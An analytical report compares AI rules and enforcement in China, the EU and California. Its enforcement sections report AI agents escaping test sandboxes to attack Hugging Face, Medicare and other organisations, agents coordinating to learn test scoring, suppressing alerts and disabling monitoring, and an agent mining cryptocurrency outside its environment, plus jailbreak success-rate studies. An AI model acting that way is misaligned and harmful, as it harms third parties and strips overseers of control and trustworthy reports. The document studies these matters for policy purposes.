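Defenders of the military can reply that it has demanding safety rules. The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, requires engineers to rank each hazard by severity and probability and to remove it through design where possible, before relying on warnings or training. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, killing 129 people, the American navy began certifying the parts that keep water out of a submarine, and it has not lost a fully certified submarine since. Servicemembers are usually the first victims of unsafe equipment, so commanders have a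 reason to care about safety even when the public knows nothing.

Khlaaf and Myers West accept that these standards are strong but worry that the Pentagon will not apply them to AI. The requirement to deploy new models within 30 days of release leaves little time to do so. The standard also calls for detailed analysis of the code in the most dangerous software, but engineers cannot determine how a large AI model will behave by reading its code.

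Military standards also leave the final decision to officials in the department that wants the system. ACHRE's answer to whether another secret release like the Green Run could happen was "a qualified yes", because the government could still cite national security to avoid public review. GAO's *Health and Safety* (1996) reports that ACHRE recommended an independent group to oversee the environmental effects of classified research. A similar group for military AI could challenge a department's judgement about risk without making its secrets public.

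## What do the AI rules of China, the European Union and the United States require?

Only China makes companies pass a government review before they offer a chatbot to the public, and the review mostly covers what the chatbot writes. The European Union has the strongest binding rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The United States has no general federal AI law. The federal government relies on voluntary promises, while California makes large developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk but cannot stop them from releasing a model.

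### China

China has no single AI law. It relies on several regulations and technical standards, and its main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, or CAC (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*).

The first of China's main AI regulations took effect in March 2022 and covers algorithms that select or rank online content. Companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations and must protect groups such as children and delivery workers. A second regulation, on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, took effect in January 2023.

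The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, matter most for frontier models. They cover services offered to the public in China. Developers must obtain their training data legally, respect intellectual property and get people's consent before training on their personal information. If a service produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

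A service that could shape public opinion or "mobilise" society must also pass a security assessment and file with the CAC. In practice, this requirement covers almost every public chatbot. A company cannot launch its service until officials accept the filing, so filing works much like a licence.

A technical standard sets out the tests. Under its 2024 version, a company had to write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. China made the document a national standard in 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but officials use it to judge filings, so a company that ignored it would probably not get its service accepted.

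Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's hidden data. Chee adds that an AI companion must remind users that it is not a real person and make users take breaks.

China addresses catastrophic risk most directly in an advisory document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026. The framework covers the misuse of chemical, biological and nuclear technology and the possibility that humans lose control of advanced AI. It proposes continual safety evaluations, human control and ways to intervene in an emergency, according to Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*.

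The Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidance on economic development in October 2026. The passage on AI is mostly about spreading the technology through industry (Yicai, *中共中央、国务院：全面实施“人工智能+”行动*, 2026), but one sentence calls for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Developers would face new duties only if ministries turned that sentence into rules.

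| Document | Date | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation rules | March 2022 | Yes |
| Rules on AI-generated media | January 2023 | Yes |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Yes |
| Labelling rules | September 2025 | Yes |
| Security standard for generative AI | November 2025 | Formally no, in practice largely yes |
| Supreme People's Court opinion on AI | September 2026 | No, it guides judges in applying existing law |
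| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | No |
| Party and State Council guidance | October 2026 | No, it directs officials |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, including manipulating people and generating sexual images of someone without their consent. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, must keep activity logs and ensure that the systems are accurate and secure. The Act sets no specific requirements for systems such as spam filters.

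The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An employer in Paris can still buy recruitment software that would not meet the Act's standards.

Separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt from some of these duties. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand advanced chips, each completing 400 trillion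 useful operations a second, would reach that figure in about a month.

The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The exemption for open-weight models doesn't apply to such models.

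The Act says little about how to do this, so independent experts drew up a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code names four dangers that developers must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
- manipulation on a large scale

Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show some other way of meeting the Act's duties.

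Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's permission under these rules before they release a model.

### The United States

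Congress has passed no general AI statute, but federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission can apply general laws to AI. The White House (2026) has proposed a national policy framework, which Congress had not enacted by July. According to Chee, the framework aims for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that existing agencies would enforce and that would keep state laws from slowing the industry.

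The federal government does test some models before release, with their developers' agreement. In May 2026 several leading companies voluntarily agreed to give its Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. An executive order then formalised this opportunity for review, according to the accounting firm EY, after the administration shelved an earlier draft because White House officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation.

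In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and disclose whether outsiders took part in them.

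SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

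The law protects employees who report such dangers. It also lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, but nobody can use it to block a release. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

Other state laws deal with more familiar harms. California requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, audio and video, and companion chatbots to remind children that they are talking to a machine. Texas bans AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but has since replaced it with a narrower one that, according to Chee, avoids mentioning discrimination.

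### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards. The companies promised to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

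The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House announced these on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over the safety of its models | End of 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of 2026 |
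| Basic company standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

These are mostly deadlines for setting up a process. The accord sets no date for completing an audit, so a company could meet all five before an auditor has finished examining any model. The promise about board committees is even weaker, since companies commit only to "aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

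Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", but it has no legal force. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that deceived consumers about its promises, but it would be punishing the company only for the deception and not for the danger. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. However, Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

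The public seems to want more regulation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. AI executives were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. These donations only partly fit the earlier argument about lobbying, because the companies are not simply resisting regulation. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes an industry urgently warning of harm while Trump and Congress are in no hurry to act.

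### The same five points in each system

The American column describes California's SB 53, because the national commitments do not bind anyone.

| | China | European Union | United States (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Generative AI services for the public, and algorithms that recommend content | General-purpose models, with stricter rules above 10^25 operations, plus banned uses and (from 2027) high-risk ones | Models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties on developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
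| Pre-release duties | Security assessment, content tests and a filing that officials can reject | Notification, testing, risk reduction and documentation, but no approval | Published safety framework and release report, but no approval |
| Dangers named | Subversion, separatism, discrimination, false information and breaches of privacy, among others | Under the code: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation | Mass-casualty weapons, crimes by unsupervised AI and loss of control |
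| Incident reporting | Illegal content promptly, serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours | Serious incidents without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the code) | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties and power to stop a release | Officials can refuse or suspend a service, with fines of up to 10 million yuan | The Commission can restrict or recall a model, with fines of up to 3% of turnover | Up to $1 million per violation, and no power to stop a release |

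The maximum fine for a company with $2 billion in revenue would be $60 million in the EU, about $1.4 million in China and $1 million per violation in California. The Chinese fine is less than 0.1% of revenue, but officials can also close the service, which probably worries a Chinese company more.

### One model in three cities

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has trained a model called Heron, using 3 × 10^26 operations. Heron can answer questions and operate a computer by itself. The company is based in Hangzhou, Paris or San Francisco, and it wants to release Heron to the public there.

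In Hangzhou, the company writes its test questions, checks its training data and submits the results to the provincial branch of the CAC, which passes them to the national office. The company cannot open Heron to the public until officials accept the filing. Heron must refuse some of the test questions, which would include one about how to overthrow the Communist Party. The Interim Measures do not specifically require the company to find out whether Heron could help someone make a nerve agent, though the Framework advises developers to evaluate such risks.

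In Paris, the company notifies the Commission once it knows that Heron will pass 10^25 operations, probably well before training ends. It tests Heron for systemic risks and reduces those it finds. If it has signed the code, it also sends the Commission a safety report. It can then release Heron without waiting for a reply, but the Commission can examine the model later and order changes.

In San Francisco, the company publishes its safety framework and a report on Heron, and releases Heron the same day. It may also have voluntarily given federal testers early access, but their findings would not stop the release.

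Suppose the company's tests show that Heron gives beginners substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. The company in Paris must by law reduce that risk. The one in San Francisco must summarise its risk assessment and follow its own framework. Releasing Heron would break the law if the framework prohibits releasing a model this dangerous, but the company wrote the framework and decided how much risk it allows. Officials in Hangzhou could refuse the filing if they knew about the result, but the standard content tests would not necessarily reveal it.

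Heron might also break into another company's computers while working on an ordinary task, without hurting anyone. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents apply mainly to whoever runs the affected network, so the victim might have to report the break-in while Heron's developer did not. In the EU, the developer would have to report it if it caused serious damage to property or breached laws that protect fundamental rights, for example by exposing personal data. California's definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. So in all three cities, the developer might have no duty to report the break-in. The White House Accord lists this danger, but its published deadlines include no duty to report an incident.

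If the company never released Heron and used it only for its own research, the order of strictness would change again. China's Interim Measures would not apply, since they exempt AI that a company does not offer to the public. The EU's duties mostly depend on putting a model on the market, although under the code developers should also consider risks that arise earlier. California's law is clearest on internal use, because large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The Chinese system is weakest before release, when a model might first escape its developer's control.

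### Content control or safety?

Carr argues that American discussion of AI rules overlooks how much China has already done. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, followed by regulation, coordination among democracies and finally agreements with China. Carr says this treats China as the last and hardest country to bring into a system that the United States and its allies have yet to build, even though China already has assessments, filing, technical standards and government oversight. Carr accepts that these differ from Amodei's evaluators but says they serve some of the same functions.

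The usual objection is that much of this system protects the regime. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024), which otherwise praised China's approach, noted that part of the safety testing checks whether a model's output agrees with socialist values. The 31 kinds of risk in the 2024 version of the standard give some idea of the proportions:

| Category | Kinds of risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information |
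| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Theft of trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of individual rights | 7 | Harm to health, privacy or reputation |
| Unreliability in specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate medical information |

By this count, the objection is overstated. Only about three of the 31 risks are plainly there to protect the state: subversion of state power, harm to national security or the country's image, and separatism or social instability. The ban on false information can serve the same purpose. Most of the rest would be familiar to a European regulator. But the standard required at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two categories and only 20 on each of the others, which gave political content more weight than its share of the list.

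The condition that triggers the review is a better argument for the objection. A company must file if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise society, regardless of how capable the model is. A modest chatbot that discusses the news therefore needs a security assessment, while a far more dangerous model that a company uses only in its own laboratory does not. This fits the earlier prediction that autocrats regulate a technology strictly when it threatens their control.

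The 31 risks do not include loss of control or help with mass-casualty weapons. The introductory part of the 2024 document told developers to pay attention to AI that could deceive humans or copy itself, and to its use in making malware or biological weapons, but it set no test for these dangers. The pass mark would also be too lenient for them. A model can fail 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass, which may be tolerable when the failures are inaccurate or offensive answers, but a single accurate answer on how to make a pathogen could be enough to do serious harm.

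Content rules can still contribute to safety. To pass the tests, a company must learn to filter training data, make a model refuse requests and correct it after release. It could use the same methods to stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon. Officials can also use the filing system to see which companies run which services and to shut a service down. The government could add tests for dangerous abilities to this existing procedure. The European Commission has to develop much of this capacity from scratch, and the American government depends on companies' cooperation.

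China also has one binding rule that comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk. Since December 2023, research on certain technologies has needed an ethics review with a second check by outside experts. These include highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that involve risks to safety or health. The requirement applies before release, so it partly fills the gap in the Interim Measures, but it covers particular uses and does not limit the capabilities of general-purpose models.

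Two pieces of evidence count against the stronger version of Carr's argument. First, the Carnegie Endowment analysis that Carr cites describes the Framework as a way to advance frontier safety without "heavy handed regulatory interventions", that is, as an alternative to regulation. The analysis also dates from October 2025, so it concerns an earlier version of the Framework. Second, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September 2026, the month when version 3.0 appeared, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be established swiftly. He would hardly ask for this if the existing system were already complete.

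Carr is therefore right that China has more binding rules than the American federal government, and that they cover more of what ordinary users encounter. The EU has a more complete system than China for catastrophic risk. California's system is narrower than both, but its binding law covers loss of control, which China's binding rules so far cover only in part.

Democracies can also place political conditions on AI. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Companies that want government contracts have reason to comply, but they can still sell models that break the rule to other customers. In China, a model that broke the government's rules on political content would not reach the public.

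### Speed and retreat

China published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect four months later. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models more than five years later. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, then signed a less strict bill, SB 53, a year later. China required labels on some AI-generated media more than three years before the EU's and California's labelling rules took effect in August 2026.

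China issued AI rules faster than the European Union, as the earlier argument about veto points predicts. The Chinese regulator could issue rules without a vote in a legislature, while a European law needed the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states. China could presumably have acted just as quickly on catastrophic risk, but it has mostly chosen to give advice instead of issuing binding rules.

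The three systems are more alike in how they have scaled back their rules. China's 2023 draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. After companies objected, regulators softened this in the final version, asking companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The EU postponed its high-risk duties, and Colorado replaced its law. Chee links Colorado's change to complaints from industry and to an executive order that threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Each government wants a successful AI industry, which gives companies influence under either kind of regime.

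### Which two systems are most alike?

The comparison depends on whether California or the federal government represents the United States. If California does, the two democratic systems are closer to each other than either is to China on four of the five points. Both identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Both leave testing to the developer and let it release the model without permission. They name nearly the same dangers, and their deadlines for reporting incidents overlap. The exception is the power to stop a release, which the EU and China have but California lacks.

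The EU has more in common with China than with the American federal government. Both the EU and China have binding rules for their whole territory, require companies to report certain incidents and can take a service or model off the market. The federal government has no general AI law that allows it to do any of this. On catastrophic risk, the federal approach is closest to China's. The White House Accord and China's Framework 3.0 both set out what companies should do about dangerous AI, but neither is binding. The Framework covers more dangers, while the accord has named signatories and dates.

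California is the better choice for most frontier models today, because five of the accord's six signatories have their headquarters there. But its law is less secure than the EU's. Congress could override it with a weaker national standard, as the White House has asked it to, whereas repealing the AI Act would take another agreement between the Parliament and the member states.

Singapore makes these differences even harder to explain by regime type. V-Dem rates it well below any of the EU's democracies, but Chee reports that it relies on voluntary frameworks and rules for particular sectors, an approach much closer to Washington's than to Beijing's. Autocracy therefore doesn't by itself lead to compulsory review, and the EU, a group of mostly democratic states, has adopted binding rules on frontier models. Regime type is a better guide to whether the government checks the political content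 of a model's answers before the public can use the model.

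## Are the AI rules enforced, and do developers behave differently?

China and the democracies both enforce AI rules, but mostly against different harms. China has acted against thousands of AI products, almost always over content, labels or missing approvals. California and the European Union have responded to developers losing control of their models, but neither had imposed a penalty by early December 2026. Leading American models have refused dangerous requests more often than Chinese ones, and American companies have disclosed serious incidents. Differences in funding, release policy and reporting could explain much of this contrast.

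### What China punishes

The CAC, China's main AI regulator, enforces its rules largely through campaigns. *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes one aimed at deepfakes and missing labels. A larger campaign began in April 2026. According to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), it was to target disinformation and harm to minors, and to check whether large models were registered and how developers reviewed the models' safety.

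| Campaign | AI products, websites and apps | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, results to June | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 |
| 2026, first phase | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| 2026, second phase | Over 2,400 | Over 5.6 million | Over 49,000 |

The first phase of the 2026 campaign came closest to regulating the models themselves. The CAC notice *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (中国网信网, 2026) lists four targets: unfiled models, weak safety filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. Officials also removed nine open-source datasets. The notice doesn't break down the 14,000 products by violation, so most of them could have been apps with missing labels.

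The second phase dealt with content people made with AI. The CAC published seven groups of typical cases, which 每日经济新闻's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reprints. The cases include fake disaster scenes, impersonations of public figures, violent cartoons for children, and videos that gave characters from classic novels new personalities. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) adds that chatbot makers such as ByteDance and Alibaba tightened their review of training data and answers.

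Chinese regulators have enforced the rules against large companies. In April 2026 the CAC found that three ByteDance products, including the video editor CapCut, had not labelled AI-generated content effectively. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that local officials summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible, but mentions no fine.

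Officials also enforce the security assessment that public services must pass. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes two cases that the CAC published on 15 September. A company in Sichuan had to take its chatbot and image generator offline because it lacked both labels and an assessment. A company in Jiangsu that resold access to other developers' models through two websites received a warning for skipping the assessment. In both cases, the CAC's safety concern was the content the service might produce.

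These figures show that the regulator is active, but they don't measure how well companies comply. The number of products in the first phase was four times the 2025 figure, which could reflect stricter inspection, more AI products or a broader definition. The totals also come from the CAC, whose officials have reason to report large numbers. But the September cases suggest that enforcement continued after the four-month campaign, contrary to the simplest version of the prediction that it fades once a campaign ends.

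None of the cases in these notices involves mass-casualty weapons or a developer losing control of a model. The closest they come is a sentence in the first notice praising the developer MiniMax for blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software. Other Chinese agencies may act on such dangers privately.

### Loss of control in California and the EU

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human direction, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

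In October the European Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as the first test of the EU's powers over AI developers. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

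The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models broke out during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute that the Act reaches that far. If the lawyers are right, the strongest binding rules on catastrophic risk do not cover the clearest recent cases of developers losing control of their models.

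California sued OpenAI on 16 November after the Hugging Face hack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices and that its conduct endangers enough people to be a "public nuisance". OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

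The suit relies on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance, not on SB 53. Bonta may have turned to these older laws because SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The older laws let a court order OpenAI to change its practices, which is a stronger remedy than SB 53 offers.

The financial penalty is harder to predict. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the combined penalty would be $400,000. If it counted a violation for each of a million deceived customers, the combined penalty would be $5 billion.

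American states also bring cases about more familiar harms. Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly hiding ChatGPT's dangers from users, including children. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, describes it as the first such suit by a state.

| Action | Main concern | Result by early December 2026 | Does it concern catastrophic risk? |
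|---|---|---|---|
| CAC campaign, first phase | Unfiled models, filters, data and labels | Thousands of products penalised or removed | Only indirectly |
| CAC campaign, second phase | Harmful or misleading content | Content removed and accounts penalised | No |
| CAC action against ByteDance | Missing labels | Corrections, warnings and penalties for staff | No |
| European Commission inquiry | Agents attacking outside organisations | Requests for information | Yes |
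| California's suit | The same, and misleading safety claims | Case pending | Yes |
| Florida's suit | Deception and harm to users | Case filed | Mostly no |

The Hugging Face attack belongs in the last column, though it was not a catastrophe, because an agent that escapes its developer's control could do far more damage if it were more capable or had a different target.

California's action is better evidence of a democratic advantage than the EU's. The Commission is examining two foreign companies, which shows little about how it would treat a European developer. California is suing one of its own most valuable companies, and Bonta holds elected office. But both governments acted only after the companies had announced the breaches. Chinese regulators could be equally firm after a similar announcement, or they could keep the matter private.

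### Do Chinese models refuse fewer dangerous requests?

Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories are less careful, and cites two tests of their models among its evidence. In one, testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI gave the models the same kinds of harmful request and counted how often each one helped.

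Neither CAISI nor Anthropic is neutral. The White House had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models as part of a plan for American leadership in AI, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that American AI was ahead. Anthropic sells models that compete with DeepSeek's. These interests make it more important to check what the test left out, but they don't make the figures wrong. A gap of 86 percentage points is too large to come from small choices in the test's design.

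CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own servers, so it did not test the filters in DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek reported in its *Nature* paper on R1, published the same month, that the model alone was about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024 and safer with those filters. DeepSeek had an interest in that result too, but it acknowledged that jailbreaks worked on R1. CAISI's method is a fair way to assess misuse, because a criminal can download the model without the filters, but it is less informative about how carefully DeepSeek runs its own service.

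According to Anthropic, a second test, an independent assessment published in April 2026, found that Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models. This suggests that the gap was not limited to DeepSeek, and the subject is closer to catastrophic risk. Anthropic gives no percentage, so the size of this gap cannot be compared with the one CAISI found.

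Refusal rates also don't measure danger by themselves, because a model may comply without being capable enough to help. Suppose a weak model complies with 94% of requests for help with a weapon, but only 5% of its answers are correct. A stronger model complies with 8%, and 60% of its answers are correct. Each would give useful help for just under 5% of requests. A better test would measure whether a model helps people complete dangerous work, with its safeguards on and off.

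### An American open-weight model did almost as badly

An older test suggests that nationality may not be the main reason for the gap. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated jailbreak on six models, with 50 harmful requests chosen at random from HarmBench, a standard collection. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits when models look unsafe, whichever country they come from.

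| Model | Developer | Open-weight? | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek, China | Yes | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | Yes | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI, United States | No | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google, United States | No | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic, United States | No | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI, United States | No | 26% |

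The difference between DeepSeek's model and Meta's was two requests out of 50. If the two models were equally easy to jailbreak, a gap at least this large would occur about half the time. But jailbreak success rates for the American models ranged from 26% to 96%, and even OpenAI's two models were 60 percentage points apart.

Cisco's results cannot establish a general rule, because only one of the six models tested was Chinese and all six are now badly out of date. They do show that comparing a Chinese open-weight model with closed American ones mixes two differences, the developer's country and whether the weights are open. Developers of open-weight models have less reason to train them to refuse requests, because users can remove that training. These developers also cannot filter what people do with a downloaded copy, or withdraw it. Anthropic criticises Chinese laboratories for releasing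 models this way, but adds that they seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private.

A developer's decision to publish a powerful model's weights is still part of its conduct. If China's government encouraged open release, the decision could be an indirect effect of Chinese policy. But it would not be an effect of autocracy in general, and an American company that made the same decision would create a similar risk.

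### Who publishes safety evaluations?

Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety results, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Leading American developers routinely describe such tests in the reports that accompany their models.

This is a real difference in disclosure, but counting companies leaves out research done outside them. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which tested Chinese and American models for seven dangers, including biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. The researchers set a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow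 line for biological and chemical risks.

The Shanghai institute has an interest in showing that Chinese AI is under control, and it chose its own thresholds. Its report nevertheless shows that Chinese researchers can test for catastrophic risks and publish uncomfortable results. The public lacks a regular account from each developer of what it tested before releasing a model and what it did about the results.

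American companies also differ from one another. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, had experts grade eight developers in December 2025, largely on public information. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies xAI and Meta received around a D, as did China's Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The grades partly reflect the institute's view of good practice, but national rules cannot easily explain a gap between companies in the same country.

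This comparison may soon become less useful because SB 53 now requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. An American company's report is therefore no longer evidence that it would have disclosed the information voluntarily. Chinese developers send test results to the CAC instead, but those filings mostly concern content, so they probably wouldn't supply the missing information about weapons.

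### What companies disclosed about the 2026 incidents

OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack the month it happened and published a fuller report on 26 August. Also in August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They appeared to have joined mainly to find out how the test was scored. California law does not require such an outside investigation.

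Hugging Face, the victim, published its own account, which said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Such an incident is hard to hide for long because another company knows about it. OpenAI's disclosures about incidents that outsiders had not noticed are a better test of its openness.

OpenAI did worse on this. Xinhua reports that California's lawsuit alleges the company told state investigators about over 80 cases in which agents escaped its control in tests, but had made only 27 of them public, or at most 34%. Some of the others may have been minor, and OpenAI might have planned to publish more. Even so, the public learned the larger number because the state could demand the information and put it in a court filing.

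The victim of an AI incident can also go months without hearing about it. The Australian publication Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but that the government did not hear of it until September. Some of that delay may have been the time OpenAI took to notice the breach. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

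| What happened | Who learned of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of Australia's Medicare portal, June 2026 | Australian government | September 2026 |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | The public | 21 July 2026 |
| 27 incidents of lost control | The public | By November 2026 |
| More than 80 incidents of lost control | California's investigators, then the public through the lawsuit | By 16 November 2026 |

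Chinese companies have disclosed incidents too. In *Let It Flow*, a December 2025 technical paper, Alibaba researchers reported that an experimental agent called ROME had, without instruction, acted outside its test environment during training and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The disclosure was voluntary and fairly candid, but it appeared in a long paper about how the team built the model, and no outside investigation accompanied it.

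China's AI rules, like its rules on laboratory accidents, mostly require reports to officials rather than to the public. These reports could help the government respond, but other developers would not learn from them, and journalists and courts could not check whether officials had responded well.

California's suit also shows how enforcement can discourage disclosure. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's announcement in early October that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Bonta also cites a later OpenAI research report, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer at another company might advise it to publish less. The subpoena encourages disclosure, because a company gains less by hiding records it expects investigators to find.

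### Explanations other than regime type

Money, rather than regime type, could explain why developers behave differently on safety. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have less revenue, capital and computing power than their American rivals. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A company short of chips has to choose between training a better model and testing the one it has. But funding cannot be the whole explanation, because Meta and xAI are rich and still received low grades for safety.

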